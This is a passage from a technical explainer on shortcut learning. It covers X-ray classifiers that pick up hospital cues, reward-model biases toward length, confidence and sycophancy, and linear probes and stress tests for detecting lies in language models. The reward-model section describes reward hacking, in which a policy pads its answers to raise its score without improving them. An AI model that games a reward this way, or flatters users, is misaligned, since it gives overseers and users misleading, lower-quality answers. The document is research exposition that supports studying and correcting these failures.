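| Token only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 15% |
| Lungs only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Best combination | 85% | 90% | 87.5% | 52.5% |

The token rule gives every patient in a hospital the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 at both A and B. Its AUC on the pooled data is 0.85.

### Confounding, selection and coincidence

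The hospital determines which token its technicians use, and its role affects which patients it X-rays and so what share of them have pneumonia. The hospital is therefore a common cause, or confounder, of the token and the pneumonia rate, and neither the token nor pneumonia causes the other. Taping a round token over the square one on an X-ray from B would change the rule's answer but not the patient's health.

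The way cases are selected can produce the same association. Suppose A and B have equal pneumonia rates, but a researcher takes only ill patients from A and only healthy ones from B. The token then predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the dataset, even though it is unrelated to pneumonia across all the hospitals' patients. Using every X-ray from both hospitals would remove this association, but not one caused by confounding. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) credits Amos Storkey with describing both situations.

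The difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH existed before anyone built a dataset, but the rates in the five adjusted datasets came from selection. A network can't distinguish the two, because it receives only the resulting combinations of images and labels. The hospital also affected the label as well as the disease. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used.

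A feature can also match the diagnosis by coincidence. In a sample of ten patients, a yes-or-no property unrelated to the disease matches all ten diagnoses with probability 1/1,024, and among 5,000 such properties, about five would match by chance. Each would do no better than guessing on new patients, so testing it on held-out patients reveals the coincidence, and a larger sample removes it. Neither step works for associations caused by confounding or selection, because new X-rays from the same source contain the same associations.

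### COVID-19 datasets with one diagnosis per source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They often took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. All the positive X-rays came from a collection of journal figures and website images, and almost all the negative ones came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding, though by the distinction above it is mainly selection.

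DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. When the networks were tested on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one case and 0.70 in the other. The researchers describe the drop to 0.76 as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is correct if performance is measured from 0.5, the score for guessing.

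The gap remained with a smaller network and with logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. It also remained when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on them, so a difference in what the labels meant is unlikely to explain it.

To find out which features the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then edited the images. In one example, replacing the marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). Exchanging random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders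 to the top of the image, where they usually appear in the positive X-rays, raised the log odds by more than 6.

These edits are better evidence than the maps because they changed a marker or the patient's position and left the lungs unchanged, although the figures are for individual X-rays. In another test, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks altered the markers and borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, so the data contained genuine signs of disease that a classifier could have learned. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance.

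### What a held-out test can detect

Both teams kept each patient's X-rays together when they split the data, so the high internal scores can't be the result of memorising patients. But a random split produces an in-distribution test, with the same mix of hospitals, tokens and diseases as the training data, so using any association in that mix can improve a rule's score.

In the two-hospital example, the token rule and the lung rule are both right 85% of the time, and even a test set of a million X-rays would not separate them. This is a case of underspecification, where the training data and the test do not determine which of several rules the network has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a general problem for the field. Which rule the network learns may depend on chance events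 in training, such as the random starting weights. DeGrave says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that one set of published training instructions can produce "a whole range of models", so he and his colleagues trained and audited hundreds of them.

Sometimes the rules do score differently on the test, but the wrong one scores higher, as with the cows and camels. In the two-hospital example, the best combination scores 87.5%, which is higher than the lung rule, partly because it labels every patient at hospital B healthy.

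Held-out data can expose the shortcut if the developer scores each hospital separately. The AUC was 0.931 on the pooled data, but 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other. The developer must know which groups to compare. Within Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers did not discover that the two departments used different makes of scanner until they looked through the images. If each source supplies only one diagnosis, separate scoring is impossible because no source contains both ill and healthy patients to compare.

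Testing a network at a new hospital is more informative than testing it where it was trained, but can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do better than chance at the new one.

### Later audits

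The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies are now historical, and the networks they tested are small by 2026 standards. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the COVID-19 models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice. Later work has examined whether the problem comes from particular marks, particular datasets or the way networks learn.

Removing the visible markings from X-rays is not enough to stop networks from learning where the images came from. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) found that networks performed just as well when everything except the lungs was blanked out, and that they still tended to learn the source of an X-ray. This agrees with the finding that most regions of an X-ray contain enough information to identify its hospital.

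Careful data collection does help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in any of three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, since each network detects only one property.

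*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still lists shortcut learning as a major reason why so few radiology models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic, and notes that more data do not necessarily help. The most recent audit, by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, covers chest X-rays, tissue slides and images of skin lesions, as well as Waterbirds and CelebA. It compares three networks on each image:

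- the network under audit
- a network trained to predict a suspected shortcut, such as a demographic attribute
- a reference network trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced

If the audited network relies on the same regions as the shortcut network, beyond what the reference network explains, those regions count as shortcut evidence. Achara and colleagues found several patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Hiding the regions with genuine evidence lowered accuracy considerably, so the networks used that evidence too.

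The audit shows that the problem is not limited to older architectures, but it can only test attributes that someone already suspects. It also does not show how large pretrained medical models behave. Pretraining alone does not guarantee that a model will avoid the problem, since the main networks in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 study started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. A larger model might have better features for recognising disease, but the same training could also make it better at recognising hospitals.

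### Predicting a disease from its effects

The features that radiologists use to diagnose a disease are effects of it. Pneumonia, for example, causes cloudy patches in the lungs, and a network restricted to the causes of pneumonia would have to ignore them. So for diagnosis, it is misleading to say, as people often do, that these networks failed because they learned correlations instead of causes.

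Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effects, and they consider it very common in machine learning. In their handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a classifier must infer the 7 from that image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise describes many classifiers as predicting causes from effects.

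Schölkopf and colleagues assume that how a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If so, P(effect | cause) stays the same when the cause becomes rarer, but P(cause | effect) generally does not. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) likewise states that conditional probabilities should stay the same when conditions change only if they run from cause to effect.

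If the assumption holds, unlabelled inputs should help a classifier that predicts a cause from its effect but not one that predicts an effect from its cause, because the input distribution carries information about P(y | x) only in the first case. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies.

In diagnosis, then, even the intended feature has an unstable meaning. With the lungs from the example, a cloudy X-ray indicates pneumonia with a probability of 96% at hospital A and 39% at hospital B, although pneumonia looks the same at both. If only the disease rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction:

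new log odds = old log odds + ln [P′(y = +1) / P′(y = −1)] − ln [P(y = +1) / P(y = −1)]

Here P′ denotes probabilities at the new hospital. Moving from A to B changes the log odds for a cloudy X-ray from 3.12 to 3.12 − 2.20 − 1.39 = −0.46 (after rounding), which gives the required probability of 39%. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning P(x | y) first, as a generative classifier does, and then applying Bayes' rule. The formula can also correct a discriminative classifier's output if the developer knows the disease rates at both hospitals.

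The correction does not help the token rule if hospitals A and B exchange disease rates. The overall rate stays at 45%, so the correction is zero, but the rule's accuracy falls from 85% to 15%. The exchange lowers P(token | disease), the share of pneumonia patients with a round token, from 89% to 11%. The analysis by Schölkopf and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that the cause and the effect have no hidden common cause.

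### Causal, stable and intended

Three questions about a feature are separate: whether it is causally connected to the disease, whether it keeps predicting the disease when conditions change, and whether the designers want the network to use it.

| Feature | Connection to the disease | Likely to predict at other hospitals? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs, for pneumonia | effect | yes | yes |
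| Hospital's token, for pneumonia | common cause | no | no |
| Chest tube, for a collapsed lung | effect, through treatment | yes | no |
| Signs of old age, for COVID-19 | age may contribute to the disease | often | no |

Zech and colleagues give the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert a tube to treat some patients with a collapsed lung, so tubes often appear on X-rays labelled with the condition. A network that detected tubes could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way. In an emergency department, however, it might miss the patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The link between the condition and the tube is causal and stable across hospitals, but it only appears once treatment has begun. An external test would detect the problem only if it included enough untreated patients.

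### When a correlated feature is legitimate evidence

One can reply that a correlated feature is evidence like any other. Doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients. DeGrave gives the example of a network that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", though unexpected and not transparent.

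The reply succeeds when the association exists among the patients the classifier will serve and there is good reason to expect it to last. For a service that reads X-rays only from hospitals A and B, using the token raises accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. If B then had an outbreak of pneumonia, the classifier would still call every patient there healthy, so someone would need to monitor disease rates and update the classifier when they change.

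The reply fails for associations created by how the images were selected. A network that identifies COVID-19 by detecting images cropped from journal articles has learned nothing that helps it diagnose new hospital patients, because their X-rays don't come from journals.

Even a lasting association can mislead a user who already knows about it. Suppose a patient at A has clear lungs. The best classifier adds 1.39 for the hospital to −1.73 for the lungs and gives a 41% probability of pneumonia. A doctor who assumes this figure reflects only the lungs may adjust it for the hospital's high disease rate, which raises it to 74%. This counts the hospital twice, as naive Bayes did with the repeated background, and makes a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia seem likely to have it.

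## Reward models: answer length as a stand-in for answer quality

A reward model is a network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better answer in each pair. They then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can learn shortcuts like any other classifier, but its shortcuts also affect its inputs, because RLHF trains the policy to produce answers that score highly.

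### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers a to b is

P(a beats b | x) = e^(r(x, a)) / (e^(r(x, a)) + e^(r(x, b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m = r(x, a) − r(x, b). When a is the answer the judge preferred, the loss for the pair is ln(1 + e^(−m)). This is the logistic loss again, with the difference between two scores as the margin.

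Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, with φₖ(a) as the value of feature k in answer a. Then

m = Σ wₖ [φₖ(a) − φₖ(b)]

Training therefore amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers. Whatever the answers share, such as the difficulty of the prompt, cancels out. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that differs systematically between preferred and rejected answers, such as accuracy, word count, bullet points or agreement with the user.

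*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature can gain weight in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same kind of loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. The feature may differ on average between preferred and rejected answers, so that it predicts the label directly. Or its differences may correlate with those of a core feature, so that it partly predicts the label through that feature. Both depend on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not help.

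A reward model of this kind is discriminative because it learns to predict which answer wins rather than to model the distribution of good answers. The term "generative reward model" can be confusing because it usually means a language model that writes out a judgement of an answer, often with reasons, rather than a model of P(x | y).

### When the longer answer wins 60% of the time

Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Quality is hard to infer from the text, so the reward model's best estimate of which answer is better matches the judge's choice only 55% of the time. If the two cues are independent given the judge's choice, length contributes ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 to the log odds and the quality estimate contributes ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The best classifier using these cues therefore always picks the longer answer, even when the quality estimate favors the shorter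 one. It agrees with the judge 60% of the time.

If a better network's quality estimate matched the judge 75% of the time, that cue would contribute 1.10, while length would still contribute 0.41. The network would follow quality whenever the two conflicted, so length would not change any of its choices, and its accuracy would rise to 75%.

Length is also far easier for a network to detect than the soundness of an argument, so a reward model may rely on length even when it could have learned a better cue.

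### What reward models respond to

In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that reward models often favoured longer answers even when these were no more helpful. Developers have since tried to remove the bias, with mixed results.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. For each school maths problem, they prepared an incorrect answer (about 180 words on average), a concise correct answer (about 170) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). None of the five models chose the correct answer equally often at both lengths, as a model without a length bias would.

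The oldest model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

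The same study found two other learned features:

- **Expressed confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.
- **Sycophancy**, or excessive agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right, then added an incorrect suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models now sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

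Another way to test for shortcuts is to edit the surface of an answer while keeping its content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used rules to change the formatting, wordiness or stock phrases of preferred answers. Several of these edits changed the margin considerably, and some reversed the ranking. A reward model they trained in the ordinary way from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored 41.3% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

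The remedy gives less weight to training pairs whose margins change most under such edits, and updates these weights throughout training. It raised the score from below chance to 50.0%, so the model still did no better than chance on these pairs. The larger Qwen3-8B improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Benchmarks can contain the same cues as training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such cues in the six parts of RewardBench2. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, then kept those that predicted the label in two separate samples. In the safety part, the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with an apologetic refusal as without one. Length and formatting distinguished the rejected answers in the Focus part, and Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality part. No pattern predicted the label in both samples for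 the part on following precise instructions.

Some of these features may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. The results also do not show that any reward model uses them, because Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance only in ordinary text classifiers. When they edited features out of the inputs, they found that BERT relied on nine of ten predictive features and RoBERTa on six. Neither model measurably relied on the feature with the highest odds ratio, although that test used only 27 examples.

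### Is length really spurious?

Length can be real evidence of quality. An answer that explains every step is longer than one that skips some, and a judge may reasonably prefer it. In the worked example, removing length from the weaker network would lower its agreement with the judge from 60% to 55%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known. By this definition, length is spurious if the other features capture everything that makes an answer good, but relevant if they miss the extra explanation in a long answer, because length then stands in for that explanation.

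Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, penalised wordy answers in the maths test, yet its scores on RewardBench2 had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. This is probably because the longer answers in the benchmark were often better, whereas those in the maths test were longer only because of padding. A correlation between score and length is therefore weak evidence of a length bias. The maths test is better evidence because it holds correctness fixed.

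Fein and colleagues want to stop wordiness alone from making a wrong answer score higher than a right one, not to make scores independent of length. They find the direction in the network's internal activations that separates long from short correct answers, and remove it. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the five-point margin they had set. This is at most a hint that correcting for length reduces agreement with human preferences. They also cite a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, who observed that existing corrections often overcorrect and lead to poor results in later use.

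### Optimising a policy against the score

A modest weight on length does little harm while the reward model only ranks existing answers. It matters much more once a policy is trained to raise the score. RLHF usually maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective is

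π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

The better network gives 1.10 to quality and 0.41 to length. If the answers in each training pair differed by 100 words, and the network learned to add 0.41 for every 100 words, then 300 words of padding would add 1.22 to an answer's score, more than the 1.10 for better quality. With β at 0.1, the padding would multiply the answer's relative probability by e^(12.2), or about 190,000.

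Length predicted quality in the original data partly because writers used more words when they had more to explain. The policy can add words without having more to explain, so the length of its answers stops being evidence of their quality. The X-ray classifiers failed at a new hospital where the old correlations did not hold. In RLHF, training itself pushes the policy toward answers that have the rewarded feature without the quality that used to accompany it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

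A reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark therefore only partly predicts the quality of the policy it will produce. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. This is partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

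### How correcting one bias can expose another

One way to correct length bias is to subtract the reward that the model gives for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the policy towards a different spurious feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution. It can happen when the features are correlated in the policy's answers, even if the correction leaves the reward for every other feature unchanged.

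A simple case shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, length and expressed confidence. In the starting model's answers both are Gaussian with variance 1, and S is their covariance matrix. Multiplying this distribution by e^(r/β) moves the average of the features by

Sw/β

where w holds the two weights. Suppose that β is 1, that length has a weight of 1 and confidence has a weight of 0.5, and that the features have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes extra words.

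| Correlation in the starting model | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 |

In the first row, the reward for length favours long, hedged answers and so exactly offsets the reward for confidence. Confidence does not change, so a developer who looked at the policy alone would see only a length problem. Removing the reward for length also removes the offset, which raises confidence by half a standard deviation. In the last two rows, the features are uncorrelated, and the same correction has no side effect.

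The reward model is identical in the second and fourth rows. In both cases, a developer who checked it on a fixed set of answers would find that the weight on length had gone to zero and the weight on confidence had stayed at 0.5, which looks like success. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting models that produce identical measurements on the fixed set, even when those measurements include the true quality of each answer. After the same correction, one policy improves without side effects, one improves but shifts to another spurious feature, one shifts without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far.

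### The evidence for substitution

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word). They used three penalty levels, including zero, and ran each with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
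| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

A penalty on tokens discourages useful words as well as hedges, so brevity itself may account for some of the lost accuracy. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already penalised wordy answers in the maths test, so the token penalty may have added a bias towards short answers instead of removing one towards long answers. The experiment is good evidence that changing the reward for length can change confidence, but it used only one policy and one reward model.

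A length penalty could favour sycophantic answers, but the evidence so far shows only that such answers tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly.

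They also re-examined a published correction that adjusts scores for length across a whole set of prompts. On one set, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Fein and colleagues' method did better on this test, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The two papers share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

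### Correcting several features at once

If correcting one feature can expose another, developers might try to correct many together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method for this called PRISM. Developers list the suspected shortcuts, such as length and tone, and PRISM changes the loss for each pair to

ln(1 + e^(−(m − λK)))

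K is close to 1 when the two answers are alike in the listed features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Pairs with similar length and tone need a larger margin to reach the same loss, so they have more influence on training, and the model can't get that margin from the listed features. A second term penalises correlations between the scores and these features. Ye and colleagues report that the reward model is more accurate on out-of-distribution preference data and that the resulting policies rely less on shortcuts.

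Moya and colleagues add pairs called ties to the training data, in which the answers are equally good but differ in spurious features, and choose the "winner" at random. Any score difference based on those features then raises the expected loss. In one test, they inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training but fewer at test time. Test accuracy was 59.3% after adding 500 randomly chosen ties and 68.4% after adding the 500 ties whose two answers the trained model scored most differently.

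Both methods require developers to know which features to target, and the policy may still exploit one they left out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every correction on at least two policies and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers after selecting or training for high scores. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out this substitution of one feature for another. The researchers note that even their recommended test can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel".

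## Linear probes for truth and lying inside language models

Researchers use linear probes to test whether a language model has produced a statement that its own internal state represents as false. A reward model scores an answer from its text, whereas a linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text from the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. To train a probe, researchers run the unchanged language model on statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer and one token, and usually fit a logistic regression to them. If the true statements in the training data also contain more familiar word combinations, the probe may use familiarity as a shortcut.

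A probe's high accuracy on held-out statements supports the conclusion that the language model's activations contain enough information to tell true statements of the same kind from false ones. People also draw two stronger conclusions that high accuracy does not establish. One is that the probe's weight vector w is the direction that represents truth, so that changing a false statement into a true one moves the activations along w. The other, stronger still, is that the model uses this direction to produce its output.

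### A weight on pure noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) not to read a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. The weights can indicate the wrong location, which could mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before deciding which tissue to remove.

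*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let d be noise that has nothing to do with it. There are two measurements:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives y exactly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. x₂ gets as large a weight as x₁, although it contains only noise and could not predict the label on its own. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Brightness was also a suppressor variable in the cow and camel photographs, since LDA gave it a negative weight even though its average was the same for both animals.

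A classifier can instead use the difference between the class means as its weights. The mean of x₁ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, a difference of 2. The mean of x₂ is 0 in both, so this classifier ignores x₂. The table compares the two classifiers when d is Gaussian with variance 1. In the last column, x₂ contains noise unrelated to the noise in x₁.

| Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy once the noises are unrelated |
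|---|---|---|
| Best classifier (1, −1) | 100% | 76.0% |
| Difference of means (2, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The better of the two classifiers depends on a relationship between two measurements, and it becomes the worse one when that relationship breaks. A classifier can therefore fail out of distribution without relying on a spurious correlation with the label.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that best predict the label a filter, and the way the measurements change with the label a pattern. They get the pattern from the filter by computing the covariance of each measurement with the classifier's output. In the example, the output is y, so the covariances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that this correction gives a suppressor no importance, while the common method of shuffling a feature and measuring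 the loss of accuracy can give it some. Shuffling x₂ lowers the best classifier's accuracy to 76%, which correctly shows that the classifier uses x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the label.

The distinction also matters when erasing a concept from a network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that removing the pattern removes the concept's linear information, while removing the filter removes only the information one detector uses. In the example, removing the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves only x₂, which contains no information about the label. Removing the filter direction (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂ = y + 2d, which still predicts the correct label 69% of the time.

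### The difference-of-means probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that a logistic regression probe can miss the direction along which a language model represents truth. Suppose the model represents an unrelated feature along another direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. If the training statements vary in that feature, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the interference, so they no longer point along the truth direction.

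The two measurements fit this description. Changing the label moves the point (x₁, x₂) along (1, 0), and the noise moves it along (1, 1), 45 degrees from the first direction. Only weights in the ratio 1 to −1 cancel the noise completely.

Marks and Tegmark propose using the difference between the average activations of true and false statements:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A mass-mean probe, more commonly called a difference-of-means probe, uses as its direction θ the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, so it needs no optimisation. If an unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out and θ points along the truth direction.

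The difference of means loses this advantage when the other feature is correlated with the label. Suppose d = 0.5y + e, where e is the remaining noise, with variance 1. The class means now differ by 3 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂. The difference-of-means rule, 3x₁ + x₂, is right 89.4% of the time, but only 59.9% if the correlation between d and the label reverses. The filter x₁ − x₂ is perfect in both cases. Here the difference of means uses a spurious feature that logistic regression would have cancelled, so it does not protect against shortcuts in general.

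For statements like those in the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version with weights Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. As they note, this is LDA, so given unlimited data that meet LDA's Gaussian assumptions, it finds the same direction as logistic regression.

The correction therefore brings back the weight on the noise measurement. In the original example, Σ has no inverse unless the measurements also contain independent noise. With noise of variance 0.1 added to each measurement, Σ⁻¹θ gives weights of 10.5 and −9.5. A probe with these weights is right 98.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the plain difference of means. The corrected probe classifies familiar data better, but the plain difference of means is a better estimate of the truth direction, and Marks and Tegmark use it when they test a probe on a different dataset.

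Even the plain version may not identify a unique direction. Developers can add such directions to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven types of prompt for computing them. The prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions worked about equally well.

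### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark tested which direction a language model uses by changing its activations and recording the effect on the output. They used LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, and simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." They first swapped activations between a true and a false version of a prompt to find where the swap changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false. One such place was the end of the statement, including the punctuation.

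They then trained probes on one kind of statement, mostly about cities or the sizes of numbers. They shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction while prompting it to label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. The score is 0 if the shift has no effect and 1 if the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones TRUE, or labels true statements FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones FALSE.

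| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
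| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of means did best in seven of eight combinations of model and true/false training set. Its advantage was large in the model with 13 billion parameters (13B) and modest in the one with 70 billion (70B). The probes were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, so these differences did not show up in their accuracy.

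The size of the shift may account for part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a tilted probe, this makes the shift shorter than the difference of means (1.41 instead of 2 in the two-measurement example). Shifts of equal length would have allowed a fairer comparison of the directions.

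The last two rows also show that a direction can change a model's verdict on truth without being specific to truth. The training text for these rows was unrelated to truth and consisted of passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The difference of means from this text still had a strong effect on the model's verdicts, probably because likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

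The probes may also use likelihood as a shortcut. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with likelihood in the statements about cities, but −0.63 in their negations, where "France" is a likely but false continuation of "Paris is not in". Training on both kinds of statement weakens this correlation, and it improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on other negated statements. Probes trained only on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. This is evidence that the truth probes used more than likelihood. However, every statement was simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

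### Lie detectors and role-play

A lie detector must also work when the language model has been told to play a character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 personas whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They had three language models answer yes-or-no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a persona, and kept the questions where the assistant was right and the persona wrong, which gave 8,916 responses.

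Von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, though one could object that an actor is not a liar. They adopt the definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role.

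In the original responses, the prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The hospital's token similarly revealed the diagnosis. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that only the answers differed.

They built three more tests in which the truth goes against a cue that usually accompanies it:

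- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong answer.
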